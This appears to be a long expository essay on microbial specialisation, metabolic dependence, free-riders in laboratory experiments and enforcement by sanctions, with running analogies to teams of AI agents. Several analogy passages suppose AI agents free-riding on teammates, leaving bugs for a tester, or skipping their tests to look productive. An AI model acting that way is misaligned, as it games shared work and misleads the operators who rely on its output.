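Without increasing returns, specialisation also requires cells to have some way to settle who does what. When cells in these models took roles at random, specialisation evolved only with increasing returns, whatever the shape of the group. A signal for assigning roles is unlikely to exist before there are roles to assign, so specialisation in nature may be more likely to start from increasing returns. An operator can assign roles to AI agents, which may make specialisation worthwhile in teams where it would not have evolved.

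### When a specialist is missing

Now suppose that each of the two agents is unavailable with probability q, independently of the other. The specialists produce something of value only when both are present. The generalists produce 4(0.25)^a when both are present and (0.25)^a when only one is. On average, specialists do better if

1 − q > (0.25)^a · (4 − 2q)

The table gives the highest value of q at which they stay ahead. The last column repeats the calculation for four agents, comparing two specialists on each task with four generalists.

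| Exponent a | One specialist per task | Two specialists per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

When returns increase strongly, specialists can be absent more than half the time and still be the better choice. When returns increase weakly, a moderate failure rate makes generalists the better choice, though a second specialist on each task helps.

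These figures assume that a specialist cannot do its missing partner's task. If it can split its effort when left alone, it produces as much as a lone generalist would, and specialists stay ahead at any q below 1 as long as a exceeds 1. The disadvantage therefore comes from dependence rather than from specialising. It also disappears if all the agents run on one service and fail together, because generalists then stop working too.

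### Coordination costs and the choice of roles

Adam Smith thought that the size of the market limits how finely people can divide their work. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1992 that the cost of coordinating specialists often sets the limit first. In their model, a larger team can divide a job into narrower specialities, which raises output per member, but it also has more trouble with poor communication and conflicting interests. The team is at its best size when the gain from adding another specialist equals the extra cost of coordination.

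In the two-agent example, if both agents are always available, coordination can use up 50 per cent of the specialists' value at a = 1.5 before generalists do better, but only 13 per cent at a = 1.1. A team whose agents spend a third of their effort reading each other's messages would therefore need fairly strong returns to specialisation.

Part of this burden comes from deciding who does what, which organisms do in very different ways. In *Salmonella enterica* infections, random fluctuations inside each bacterium determine whether it invades the gut tissue and triggers inflammation that kills both it and its competitors. In filaments of the cyanobacterium *Anabaena cylindrica*, a cell becomes a nitrogen-fixer if its neighbours fix too little, which spaces the fixers evenly. In some ant societies, genes strongly influence whether an individual becomes a queen or a worker.

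Cooper, Peña and colleagues (2020), in *Dividing labour in social microorganisms*, worked out when coordination is better than chance. In their model, helpers do not reproduce and the other cells benefit from their help. Random choice costs nothing but often gives a group too many or too few helpers. Coordination always gives the best mix but uses up a fraction c of the group's reproduction. It pays if

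c < (2ε − 1)/n

Here n is the number of cells and ε, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how essential the help is. Below ε = ½, having helpers brings no net benefit. When help is fully essential (ε = 1), coordination is worth up to 10 per cent of reproduction in a group of ten, but only 0.1 per cent in a group of a thousand, where random choices average out. At ε = 0.6, coordination is worth 2 per cent in a group of ten.

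If the two agents in the example each pick a task at random, they pick the same one half the time, and the group's value is then zero. Random specialists therefore do better than generalists only when a exceeds 1.5. Assigning the tasks with a line in each agent's prompt avoids this problem and takes almost no effort, so random roles make sense mainly in very large systems that no single operator controls. Agents can also learn roles through training, which a later section covers.

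Roles are normally genetic when a group's members belong to different species, whose abilities already differ. With genetic roles, a new group may lack one of them. If two types are equally common, a group founded by two random cells has a 50 per cent chance of containing only one type. With ten founders, the chance is about 0.2 per cent. Using more founders reduces this risk but conflicts with a defence against free-riders from the previous section, which was to found each group from very few cells.

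Roles also differ in how long they last. *Division of labour as key driver of social evolution* reports that in termites that live inside the wood they eat, all members do all the tasks, typically in an order set by age. In species that forage outside the nest, individuals develop towards either reproduction or support. The wood-dwellers can specialise temporarily without permanently losing the ability to do other tasks.

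### How dependence evolves

Selection may not preserve temporary roles. Cooper and West found that selection favours extreme specialisation, in which some members depend completely on others' help. Michod et al. (2006) describe the same change in the evolution of multicellular organisms, where cells that specialise in survival or reproduction lose their autonomy to the group.

*The Black Queen Hypothesis* (Morris, Lenski and Zinser, 2012) explains how dependence can also evolve between species that have no shared interest. The name refers to the queen of spades, which players of Hearts usually try to avoid. The paper's main example is *Prochlorococcus*, a very abundant photosynthetic ocean bacterium that lacks an enzyme for breaking down hydrogen peroxide. Sunlight produces enough peroxide in sterile seawater to kill a pure culture within hours, but in the ocean other microbes remove it.

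The process begins with a function that leaks benefits. Peroxide passes easily through cell membranes, so a microbe that clears it from its own interior also lowers the level in the surrounding water. A neighbour that loses the enzyme still gets some protection and saves the resources that went into making it. The relative saving is

B = (Q_A − Q_M)/Q_A

where Q_A and Q_M are the amounts of the scarcest nutrient needed to build an ancestral cell and a mutant cell. The enzyme contains iron, and *Prochlorococcus* saves about 0.2 per cent of its iron by not making it. This sounds negligible, but Morris and colleagues calculate that a single mutant with that advantage could have descendants making up 99 per cent of the world's *Prochlorococcus* in under 125 years, if nothing opposed it.

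The opposing force is the cost of having too little protection. For a mutant that cannot survive alone, and whose growth rises in proportion to the protection it gets, the cost is

C = (k_M − k)/k_M

where k is the protection it receives and k_M is the amount it needs for full growth. The mutant spreads while B is greater than C. With a saving of 0.2 per cent, losing the enzyme pays as long as the community still provides more than 99.8 per cent of the protection needed. With a saving of 10 per cent, it pays until protection falls to 90 per cent. At that point further loss brings no advantage, and the remaining providers are just enough to support the community.

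The species that end up as providers may simply be the ones that were slowest to lose the function. A mutant that has lost the function can coexist with its ancestors if they are the only providers. It can drive them extinct if unrelated species provide enough and do not compete with it.

A species that has lost one function gains more from losing the next. Suppose a cell needs 100 units of iron and several of its functions use 10 units each. The first loss saves 10 per cent. After five losses the cell needs only 50 units, so the sixth saves 20 per cent. Species that still provide these functions have not made these savings, so the same mutation helps them less, and over time it becomes harder for them to produce successful dependent strains. Morris and colleagues therefore suggest that a species that provides one function may become more likely to provide others. *The pan-genome as a shared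 genomic resource* points out that a species that keeps every function has an advantage after a crash in numbers, because it can still do everything it needs.

The hypothesis requires enough leakage, which is not guaranteed. *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities* (2026) combined a mathematical model with imaging of single *E. coli* cells. Auxotrophs surrounded by normal cells outgrew them only if the researchers added amino acids or if leakage passed a threshold. Clusters of auxotrophs did especially badly because they used up the small local supply. So assortment, which protects contributors in the shared-good game, can also prevent dependence from spreading.

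Cells lose a function one lineage at a time, and each new mutant has to live with whatever supply remains, which can gradually halt the loss. AI agents may lack this limit. If a model update removes the ability to write tests from every copy at once, the number of capable testers can immediately fall below the minimum the group needs.

### How this differs from exploitation

A mutant that has just lost a function usually free-rides on its own ancestors, but Morris and colleagues argue that it need not harm other species that provide the function. Dependent cells harm their providers only if the same resource limits both. *Prochlorococcus* gets its energy from light, while many of its providers live on organic carbon that it helps to supply. If losing an enzyme lets it grow faster, its providers may gain too.

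The providers remove peroxide to protect themselves, so they are not making a sacrifice either. *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities* (2024) therefore calls them passive helpers rather than cooperators. Hamilton's rule explains why a cell might help its relatives at a loss to itself. The Black Queen hypothesis instead explains why a cell might stop doing something that its neighbours, related or not, already do for it.

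In a coding team, one agent could come to depend on another with or without harming it. If a builder stops checking for security flaws because the company scans all code anyway, the scanner loses nothing. But if the builder and tester share a token budget and the builder leaves its bugs for the tester to find, the builder gains at the tester's expense.

### Dependence that lowers output

Mutual dependence can look like efficient specialisation without being efficient. Oliveira, Niehus and Foster (2014) modelled microbes that use resources to make several secretions, each of which helps neighbouring cells. The starting strain makes everything it needs. One mutant stops making one secretion and relies on its neighbours' supply, and another does the same with a different secretion. The two mutants can then supply each other, although each arose by exploiting other cells. Because fewer cells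 make each secretion, the community is less productive than the self-sufficient strain would have been.

In the two-agent example, there are no increasing returns to make up for lost value. At a = 0.8, two generalists that each drop a task reduce the group's value from 1.32 to 1. In the microbial model, mutual exchange evolved only at intermediate levels of mixing. With too little mixing, a specialist rarely meets the partner it needs, and with too much, cells that make nothing can exploit both partners. Oliveira, Niehus and Foster concluded that natural selection will often limit cooperation between species.

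Later work has disputed how restrictive the conditions are. In grid simulations based on six *E. coli* genotypes that differed in whether they made and released amino acids, dependent partners did well under a broad range of conditions. They formed clusters, which limited exploitation by non-producers. *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation* accepts that cooperation between species needs special conditions, but argues that dependence does not, since a simple loss of function can produce it.

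Researchers have not established how often microbes help each other. *Life Finds a Way* (Maley, Gershenson and Kauffman, 2025) contrasts a survey by Foster and Bell, in which most pairs of strains harmed each other on balance, with a screen of 180,408 interactions among twenty soil bacteria, in which helpful effects were common. The proportion of pairs in the screen with any helpful effect ranged from about a fifth to well over half, depending on the food source. Most of the helpful effects went one way, with one strain growing better at the other's expense, which fits exploitation better than mutual exchange.

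Removing one agent at a time from an AI team, as *PublicAgent* did, cannot show whether the team does better than generalists would. Testing that requires comparing the team with generalist agents that have the same total budget.

### Why recovery is harder than loss

Many mutations can disable a gene, but few can repair it. Bacteria can also lose genes when the loss saves no resources. *Metabolic Complementation in Bacterial Communities* describes bacteria confined inside host cells, whose populations are so small that harmless gene losses can become permanent by chance. Biologists call this one-way process Muller's ratchet.

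A cell that regains a lost function by acquiring a working gene from another organism gives up the saving B and avoids the cost C, so it spreads only if C is now greater than B. While other organisms still provide the function, that cell is at a disadvantage. If they disappear, C may rise so much that the dependent population dies before any cell regains the function. The gene for the enzyme that breaks down peroxide has moved between species many times, yet no sequenced *Prochlorococcus* genome contains it, which suggests to Morris and colleagues that it would bring no net benefit. A cell that has lost five functions would still be dependent after regaining one.

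For AI agents, a saved model removes the genetic obstacle but not the economic one. Keeping a builder's testing skills up to date costs money and brings no visible return until the specialist tester fails. By then, a saved model that hasn't been updated may no longer work with the current tools.

### When one partner disappears

When members of a group depend on each other, losing one can cause the loss of others. *Disruption of cross-feeding interactions by invading taxa can cause invasional meltdown* (Herren, 2020) simulated this in more than seven million communities, each starting with 20 types of microbe. Each type needed five of eight nutrients and released the other three. Some types passed what they released directly to particular partners, and Herren varied the number of these links. Once a community had settled, she added a strong competitor with no such links.

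Newcomers established themselves in nearly every community where competition and cross-feeding were weakest, and in under 1 per cent of those where both were strongest. But they did the most damage at intermediate levels of cross-feeding, where a successful newcomer generally reduced both the number of types and the total number of cells. It also left nutrients unused, which made it easier for a second newcomer to get in.

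Herren explains this by counting how many partners supplied the nutrient that limited each type's growth. With few links, hardly any type relied on a partner, so removing one had little effect on the rest. With many links, most types had several suppliers. With an intermediate number of links, types often relied on a single supplier, and if the newcomer outcompeted that supplier, everything that depended on it could disappear too. The communities became most vulnerable to a second newcomer when types averaged fewer than one supplier of their limiting nutrient.

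The result depends on the newcomer taking resources without joining the exchange. When Herren let newcomers form links as the original types did, the first newcomer no longer made the community easier to invade. The newcomers also started at the same abundance as the original types, so the simulations do not test whether a very rare type could invade.

A similar failure could follow if an operator replaced a coding team's tester with a cheaper one that reported only "pass" or "fail". The new tester might also be faster, but a builder that relied on detailed failure reports would write worse code, leaving the reviewer more bugs to catch. A second source of failure reports would prevent this, even if the team rarely used it.

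## Laboratory experiments: cooperating microbes faced with free-riders

Microbiologists test the theory of free-riding by building strains that differ in whether they contribute, growing them together and counting each strain over generations. They usually give each strain a different colour of fluorescent protein so that a machine can tell the cells apart. Free-riders win some of these experiments and lose others, and small changes in growing conditions often determine the outcome.

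### Yeast that digests sugar outside the cell

Baker's yeast prefers glucose and fructose, but it can live on sucrose (table sugar) by making invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into the other two. The enzyme sits between the cell's membrane and its outer wall, so a producer keeps only about 1 per cent of the sugar it frees.

Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden created a strain that makes no invertase and grew it alongside producers. In most cases, the two strains settled into a stable mixture, according to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*. The researchers explained this coexistence with the shared-good game.

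*Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"* (2025) disputes that this was ever a puzzle about cooperation. On sucrose alone, a rare producer grows faster than a non-producer would in the same conditions, because it keeps that 1 per cent. The paper argues that researchers expected a collapse only because they had labelled invertase a public good. The measurements stand, but producers survive in the mixture because making invertase partly benefits the cell that makes it, so the result is weak evidence about goods whose makers keep nothing.

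MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of "Cheats" and "Co-Operators" Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, found that yeast populations could do best with both producers and non-producers present. In those conditions, the non-producers are more like the growth specialists that Giri and colleagues describe than like parasites.

Earlier yeast experiments started every growth cycle at the same density, which hid any effect of free-riders on the size of the population. Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, let the density vary. Each day they moved 1/667 of every culture into fresh sucrose medium, however many cells it contained, and left it to grow for 23.5 hours. They started 60 cultures at different densities and with different proportions of producers, and followed them for five days, or about 50 generations.

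Some cultures died out, while the others approached the same mixture, in which only 8.6 per cent of the cells made invertase. A culture's fate depended on the combination of its density and its proportion of producers. When producers are scarce, so is glucose, and every cell grows slowly, but producers grow a little faster than free-riders because they keep some of the glucose they make. Once there are enough producers to fill the medium with glucose, all the cells grow fast, and free-riders grow fastest because they don't use resources to make the enzyme. The proportion of producers therefore rises in a sparse culture, which recovers if this happens soon enough. In the cultures that died out, the proportion of producers was still rising as the population collapsed.

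Free-riders hardly affected the size of the population at equilibrium. Mixed cultures held 57,800 cells per microlitre, and cultures of producers alone held 59,600. The difference appeared when Sanchez and Gore diluted the cultures more harshly:

| Change in daily dilution | Producers only: cultures surviving | Mixed with free-riders: cultures surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000-fold for one day, then back to 667-fold | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
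| 667-fold to 1,739-fold at once | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| 667-fold to 1,333-fold, then to 1,739-fold ten days later | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The number of producers left after dilution explains the result in the first row. After a 32,000-fold dilution, each 200-microlitre well would receive about 370 producers from a pure culture but only about 31 from a mixed one, too few to restore the glucose supply before the next dilution. Stronger dilution also keeps a culture at low density for more of each day, which favours producers. In the gradual version, the intermediate step presumably gave producers time to become more common.

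The day before one kind of culture collapsed, its total output was almost the same as the other kind's. Total output could be an equally poor warning sign for a group of AI agents in which a few members do the shared work. Cutting the group's budget for a day, or removing some members at random, would test its health better than measuring its usual output.

The two yeast strains differed in more than whether they made invertase, which makes the result harder to interpret. The producers had a defective gene for making the amino acid histidine and relied on histidine in the medium, while the non-producers had a working copy.

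### Two strains that feed each other

Shou, Ram and Vilar (2007), in *Synthetic cooperation in engineered yeast populations*, built a two-way exchange from scratch. One yeast strain could not make adenine, a building block of DNA, and the other could not make the amino acid lysine. At first the pair simply died when mixed without supplements, because neither strain released enough of what the other lacked. Shou and colleagues then gave each strain a mutation that disabled the feedback by which a cell stops making more of a substance than it needs. With both mutations in place, the pair could live without supplements. (The substance released as "adenine" is in fact its derivative hypoxanthine, according to later work on the same pair in *Disentangling strictly self-serving mutations from win-win mutations in a mutualistic microbial community*.)

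The exchange was clumsy. Cells released their surplus mainly as they died, and the lysine-releasers did not start dying until about 70 hours after the experimenters withdrew the supplements. By then most of their partners were dead. For the pair to grow at all, supply has to exceed consumption over a full round of feeding:

(A_s / A_c) · (L_s / L_c) > 1

Here A_s is the adenine that one cell supplies before it dies, and A_c is the adenine needed to make one new partner cell. L_s and L_c are the corresponding quantities for lysine. As in Bull and Harcombe's equations, the two partners' contributions multiply, so a partner that supplies a lot can make up for one that supplies little. The measured value was about 22.

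Even so, a culture could fail if it was so thin that cells starved before their partners' nutrients built up. Cultures with at least ten times the minimum density and number of cells always survived, whether they started with one lysine-releaser per 100,000 partners or with 10,000 lysine-releasers per partner. In cultures that started at ratios of 1,000:1, 1:1 and 1:1,000, the ratio oscillated and then settled between 5:1 and 1:5. After ten rounds of dilution and regrowth, or about 70 generations, cultures could restart from a density roughly 100 times lower than before. The pair was ecologically stable over a very wide range of starting conditions. Shou and colleagues added no free-riders, so they did not test whether the pair was evolutionarily stable.

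Waite (2013), in *Environmental Stress Can Favor Cooperation by Triggering an Adaptive Race*, a doctoral thesis from Shou's laboratory, mixed equal numbers of three strains in liquid, where every cell had the same access to nutrients. The contributor needed lysine and released adenine, its partner released lysine, and the free-rider needed lysine but released no adenine. When lysine was plentiful, the free-rider grew 1.8 per cent faster than the contributor. With that advantage, free-riders should have outnumbered contributors by about two to one after 40 generations and kept increasing until the exchange failed.

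Identical cultures had opposite outcomes. In some, free-riders outnumbered contributors by 280 to 1 in under 40 generations, and most of the cells were dead or dying. In others, contributors outnumbered free-riders by 16 to 1, and follow-up experiments confirmed that the free-riders in such cultures went extinct. Contributors won in 31 of the 64 cultures that started with equal numbers of each type.

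Mutations decided the outcome much more than free-riding did. Lysine was scarce for contributors and free-riders alike, and a few cells of each type carried mutations that helped them take it up, mostly by keeping transporter proteins on the cell surface for longer. Waite estimates that one such mutant doubled every 3.4 hours, compared with 18.5 hours for its ancestors. The 1.8 per cent advantage from free-riding hardly mattered by comparison, and the type that happened to have the best mutant won what Waite calls an "adaptive race".

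Rematches support the explanation. Contributors from cultures they had won beat the original free-riders in 41 of 42 new cultures, and free-riders from cultures they had won beat the original contributors in all 48. When Waite varied the starting numbers, the contributors' chance of winning roughly equalled their initial share of the two competing types, as expected if the same mutations are available to both.

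Winning one race does not protect contributors for good, because a well-adapted contributor can mutate into an equally well-adapted free-rider. Waite built matched pairs of this kind and raced them. Contributors won 11 cultures, free-riders won four, and two were undecided. In nature, a new free-rider would start as a single cell rather than as half of the competitors. If the chance of winning still tracks the starting share when that share is tiny, the new free-rider would almost never win a race. But its small advantage would let it become more common between races.

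Among AI agents, free-riding could likewise spread or disappear because of an unrelated trait. If users adopt whichever agent writes the best code, and that agent happens to skip its tests, skipping tests will spread even if it saves very little work.

### How surfaces keep free-riders out

On a surface, clustering with relatives protects a single shared good from free-riders, but it doesn't obviously protect two-way exchange. A contributor needs a different strain beside it, and a cluster of free-riders is just as likely to have that strain beside it. Since free-riders also grow slightly faster, clustering should, if anything, favour them.

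In *Spatial self-organization favors heterotypic cooperation over cheating*, Momeni, Waite and Shou (2013) found that contributors still outcompeted free-riders on surfaces. They scattered the same three strains at random on small columns of agarose gel, at 3,000 cells per square millimetre. When the gel contained adenine and lysine, free-riders gained on contributors over six to eight generations, as expected from their faster growth. Without these supplements, contributors gained instead.

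Growth itself produces assortment from a random start, although the cells cannot recognise one another. A lysine-releaser that lands beside a contributor receives adenine and divides, while one that lands beside a free-rider receives no adenine from it and grows poorly. After a few generations, contributors have more lysine-releasers as neighbours than free-riders do. Momeni and colleagues found that the less a free-rider contributed, the more thoroughly it was excluded.

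The process needs empty space for the cells to grow into. The contributors' gains levelled off as the surface filled up, but continued for longer when the gel extended beyond the original patch of cells.

To confirm that position was responsible, Momeni and colleagues mixed the cells on some surfaces every day. The first attempt gave erratic results because adaptive races occurred again, so they first let the strains adapt in liquid, chose two cultures in which free-riders were steadily increasing, and grew cells from them under different conditions. Contributors gained on undisturbed surfaces, while free-riders gained in liquid and on surfaces mixed daily. The adapted strains may have differed in other mutations, so the team simulated communities in which no mutations occurred. Contributors again gained only on an undisturbed surface, whether the free-rider's growth advantage was 2 or 8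 per cent.

Experiments with bacteria gave a similar result. In *Privatization of cooperative benefits stabilizes mutualistic cross-feeding interactions in spatially structured environments* (2016), Germerodt, Pande and colleagues studied two species that they had engineered to release extra amino acids. In well-mixed liquid, non-contributors grew better than contributors because they had free access to everything released. On a flat surface, non-contributors grew much less and survived only at the edge of the contributors' colonies, according to the Max Planck Society's *Cooperating bacteria isolate cheaters* (2015). Tightly packed contributors use up most of the amino acids before they spread far, so the cluster as a whole has a large private share even if each cell gives away most of what it makes.

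This works only if partners meet early enough. *Time of first contact determines cooperator success in a three-member microbial consortium* (2025) combined plate experiments with simulations of two contributors and a free-rider. The free-rider's final share depended on how far apart the contributors started and how quickly they could grow across the gap. In the simulations, a larger growth penalty for contributing slowed this early growth and left more free-riders at the end. The penalty also puts contributors at a disadvantage after they meet.

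AI agents that share one message board are like cells in a shaken flask, because free-riders can reach everything on it as easily as contributors can. Private channels between fixed partners would create neighbourhoods. But contributors would gain as they did on the gel only if the partners they served well also multiplied, or took on more work, in the same neighbourhood.

### Costly help that evolved in the laboratory

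In the experiments described so far, researchers built the contributors. *Novel cooperation experimentally evolved between species* (Harcombe, 2010) describes an experiment that started with a partner that contributed nothing. It paired *Salmonella* with a strain of *E. coli* that could not make the amino acid methionine. The only food supplied was the milk sugar lactose, and *Salmonella* lived on carbon-containing waste from the *E. coli*. On a structured surface, *Salmonella* evolved to excrete methionine, even though this reduced its own fitness.

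The new behaviour disappeared if *Salmonella* no longer fed on the waste or if the spatial structure was missing. Both conditions match Bull and Harcombe's prediction from a year earlier. Spatial structure mattered because the methionine mostly fed the *E. coli* next to the cell that had excreted it.

Later work shows that the result can be repeated but is not guaranteed. In *Parallel Mutations Result in a Wide Range of Cooperation and Community Consequences*, eight *Salmonella* strains evolved to excrete enough methionine to support the *E. coli*, though the amounts varied widely. However, *Identification potentiating mutations synergistic epistasis enabled evolution inter species cooperation* notes that cells usually have several layers of control against overproducing a substance that takes many resources to make. A single mutation may often fail to overcome them all, so help that uses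 many resources may require two or more changes that work together.

*Evolution of bidirectional costly mutualism from byproduct consumption* reports that when the partners evolved further on plates, *E. coli* also began to sacrifice some of its own growth to help *Salmonella*. It did this by secreting the sugar galactose. Galactose secretion arose repeatedly in separate communities, but *E. coli* that secreted galactose persisted alongside *E. coli* that did not. As with yeast on sucrose, the outcome was a mixture of members that contributed more and members that contributed less.

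### Contributors that lose in every group but gain overall

Contributors can also survive in liquid if the population consists of many separate groups. Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009) showed this with engineered *E. coli* in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*. Producers released a signal that switched on antibiotic resistance in producers and non-producers alike. The producers' share fell within each group, but groups with more producers grew so much more that the producers' share of the whole population rose, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

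As a made-up example, suppose that contributors multiply tenfold in a group where they are common and twofold in a group where they are rare. In both groups, free-riders multiply by 20 per cent more than contributors do.

| Group | Contributors and free-riders at the start | Contributors and free-riders at the end | Contributors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 and 10 | 900 and 120 | 90% falls to 88% |
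| B | 10 and 90 | 20 and 216 | 10% falls to 8% |
| A and B together | 100 and 100 | 920 and 336 | 50% rises to 73% |

The gain is temporary unless something keeps creating uneven groups. If A and B stay separate, the share of free-riders keeps rising in both until they dominate. If the experimenter pools the cells and founds new groups of many thousands, every group starts with about 73 per cent contributors, so none has an advantage. The share of contributors then falls in every group. If the experimenter instead founds each group from a few cells, chance makes the groups uneven again.

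When two microbes depend on each other, a group founded by very few cells may lack one of them. *Population dynamics of microbial cross-feeding are determined by co-localization probabilities* (2021) found that free-riders outcompeted contributors when the average number of founders was either too high or too low. A group helps contributors most if it contains both partners and no free-rider. If cells of all three types arrive at random, with an average of 0.1 of each type per group, about 0.8 per cent of groups meet this condition. The share peaks at 15 per cent when the average is 1.1, and falls below 1 per cent when it is five. Adding a third necessary partner would narrow the favourable range further, which is a reason to expect trouble in communities with many roles.

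Group structure and adaptive races can also sustain cooperation together. Waite describes an experiment with Benjamin Kerr's laboratory on the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, in which contributors release enzymes that digest protein and free-riders don't. The bacteria lived in small, separate populations with some migration between them. Contributors kept up with free-riders only when antibiotics also stressed the cells. One possible explanation, which the researchers were still testing, is that isolated contributors can feed themselves and multiply, so they have more chances to produce a resistant mutant than isolated free-riders, which cannot grow.

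Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, engineered bacteria that needed a shared compound to survive an otherwise lethal stress. As free-riders spread, the population crashed, and the crash contributed to the recovery of cooperation when spatial constraints divided up the survivors. This is consistent with the effect of group size, since a crash leaves fewer cells to found each new group, which makes groups containing only contributors more likely. An operator of AI agents would probably do better to replace free-riders directly, because waiting for such a recovery would mean a long interruption.

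### How far engineered strains resemble wild ones

Laboratory experiments show what free-riders can do once present, but not how common they are outside the laboratory. Bozdag and Greig (2014), in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, looked for free-riders among 110 yeast strains from natural habitats and found that all of them had an invertase gene and produced the enzyme. Three other strains, from sucrose-rich nectar, had extra copies of the gene and made more invertase. They suggest that strains may differ because some live where there is more sucrose, rather than because some exploit others. MacLean and colleagues, by contrast, describe wild-caught yeast as varying in whether it can produce invertase at all, so the evidence may depend on which collections researchers sample.

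Free-riders seem rare in wild *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* too. A survey cited in *Selection on non-social traits limits the invasion of social cheats* found that only eight of 345 natural isolates used iron-capturing siderophores without producing their share. Yet such mutants arise easily in the laboratory and often spread there. The article attributes their rarity in nature to bacteria constantly adapting to pressures unrelated to sharing. This resembles Waite's race with the proportions found in nature, where contributors vastly outnumber free-riders and so are far more likely to get the next useful mutation.

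Laboratory experiments may overstate the danger from free-riders by starting with many of them. In Waite's main experiments, free-riders made up a third of the culture on the first day. The experiments may also understate the danger, because most lasted only weeks or less, leaving little time for new kinds of free-rider to appear. It is also unclear how the results extend to larger communities. According to the Max Planck Society, the bacterial surface experiments had not yet included more than two exchanging partners, or contributors that had evolved naturally.

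Engineered contributors also respond unusually little to free-riders. Shou and colleagues made theirs by disabling the controls that limit production, so the cells cannot cut back when a free-rider takes the benefit. Many wild microbes, however, can adjust what they release, and an AI agent can stop helping a teammate as soon as it detects that the teammate gives nothing back.

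## Laboratory experiments: cooperation enforced by sanctions, policing and controlled production

Enforcement removes the advantage of free-riding if a free-rider loses more to penalties, on average, than it saves by not contributing. Let s be the saving, d the chance of detection and P the penalty. Free-riding does not pay if

d · P > s

If free-riding saves 2 units and the chance of detection is 25 per cent, the penalty has to exceed 8 units to deter it. If the chance of detection rises to 50 per cent, a penalty above 4 units is enough. Selection has the same effect in microbes, even though they don't calculate these odds, because it favours whichever type grows faster on average.

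The penalty has to be larger if contributors sometimes receive it by mistake. If free-riders have a 25 per cent chance of being penalised and contributors have a 5 per cent chance, the penalty has to exceed 2/(0.25 − 0.05), or 10, because only the difference between the two chances deters free-riding. Penalties also have a ceiling, because an expelled member loses only what it would have gained by staying. An AI agent that stands to earn 6 units over the rest of a project expects to lose 1.5 at 25 per cent detection, which is less than the 2 it gains by free-riding. The operator would have to catch it more than a third of the time to deter it.

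### Who pays for enforcement

Detecting and penalising free-riders takes resources too. Suppose each member of a group of ten can spend 1 unit on checking the others, and each unit spent prevents 3 units of losses that the group would have shared equally. A member that checks then gets back only 0.3 units from its own checking. If all ten check, each has a net gain of 2 units, but a member that leaves the checking to the other nine gains 2.7.

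Enforcement is itself a shared good, so a member can do all its other work and still free-ride by leaving enforcement to others. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2015) call this the second-order free-rider problem in *Collective punishment is more effective than collective reward for promoting cooperation*, and note that it affects rewards as well as punishments.

One solution is to pay specialists to punish non-cooperators. In *Emergence of specialized third-party enforcement*, Mohlin, Rigos and Weidenholzer (2023) point out that enforcers strong enough to do this may also be strong enough to take their clients' resources and do nothing in return. In their model, a reputation system solves this problem by letting enforcers sanction other enforcers who fail to punish. An auditing agent with the power to remove its teammates would need a similar check.

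Enforcement can also last because it benefits the enforcer directly or is a side effect of something the enforcer does anyway. Most of the biological examples below work in one of these ways.

### Is enforcement central to cooperation?

Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019), in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, reviewed cooperation at every scale from genes within a genome to partnerships between species. They found mechanisms that suppress selfish behaviour at all of them. They define enforcement as an action that evolves, at least partly, to reduce selfish behaviour among cooperating partners. In their notation, the selfishness that a member experiences is

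y(a) = Σ β_i(a) · z_i(a)

Here, a is how much the member invests in enforcement, z_i is how selfishly partner i behaves, and β_i is how strongly the member interacts with that partner. Enforcement can reduce β_i for selfish partners, as when a bumblebee stops visiting a plant that offers too little nectar. It can also reduce z_i, as when workers of one ant species physically restrain a nestmate that challenges the breeding female.

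Relatedness can explain why a worker bee helps her mother, but not why a fig tree and a wasp cooperate. Enforcement is possible in both cases, which is the main reason Ågren and colleagues consider it central to cooperation. Comparisons between species support this view. Fig trees can abort fruit in which a wasp has laid eggs without pollinating, and wasps pollinate more often in the fig species that do this most readily. Among social bees, wasps and ants, workers are less likely to develop active ovaries in species where other workers remove their eggs more effectively.

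The team also modelled several systems at different scales, and enforcement evolved in all of them over a wide range of conditions. A heavy burden on the enforcer could prevent enforcement from evolving or make it less effective. This burden tends to be lighter when one partner has much more power than the other, as a host has over its microbes.

Ågren and colleagues acknowledge that their survey covers only cases where researchers had looked for enforcement. They also think cooperation within microbial groups depends on relatedness, perhaps more than in any other system. The evidence for enforcement is therefore weaker for a colony of one bacterial species than for partnerships between species. Teams of AI agents from different owners are more like these partnerships, because their members have no shared interest arising from common descent.

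In *Broad definitions of enforcement are unhelpful for understanding evolutionary mechanisms of cooperation*, Engelhardt and Taborsky (2020) accepted the review's central argument but objected to its definition of enforcement. They thought the definition strayed too far from the word's everyday meaning, and that the review did not sufficiently separate harming free-riders from helping contributors. Ågren, Davies and Foster replied that a host can favour a useful microbe by feeding it or by poisoning its rivals, and that both can have the same effect on how cooperation evolves.

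The two methods can still cost the enforcer very different amounts. If nine out of ten group members contribute, rewarding contributors means paying nine times, while punishing free-riders means paying once. Punishment costs less as more members contribute, though someone still has to check who is contributing.

### Plants that sanction their partners

Soybeans and other legumes house bacteria called rhizobia in small root swellings called nodules. The bacteria convert nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them. Because one plant may host many strains, a strain that supplied no nitrogen could live on food the plant made using nitrogen from the others.

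In *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism*, Kiers and colleagues (2003) stopped a normally cooperative strain of rhizobia from supplying nitrogen by replacing the air around it with argon and oxygen. These rhizobia reproduced about half as much as those in normal air. The result was similar whether the researchers treated whole plants, half of a root system or single nodules. The plants seemed to penalize the rhizobia by reducing the nodules' oxygen supply.

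The experiment used one strain throughout, so genetic differences cannot explain the result. But it measured only the penalty for not fixing nitrogen, not how much a strain would benefit by stopping, so it does not show that the penalty exceeds the benefit. The plant benefits from imposing sanctions because it can use the resources it withholds from nodules that don't fix nitrogen elsewhere. *Sharing the sandbox*, a review of bacterial cooperation, treats such sanctions as a form of policing.

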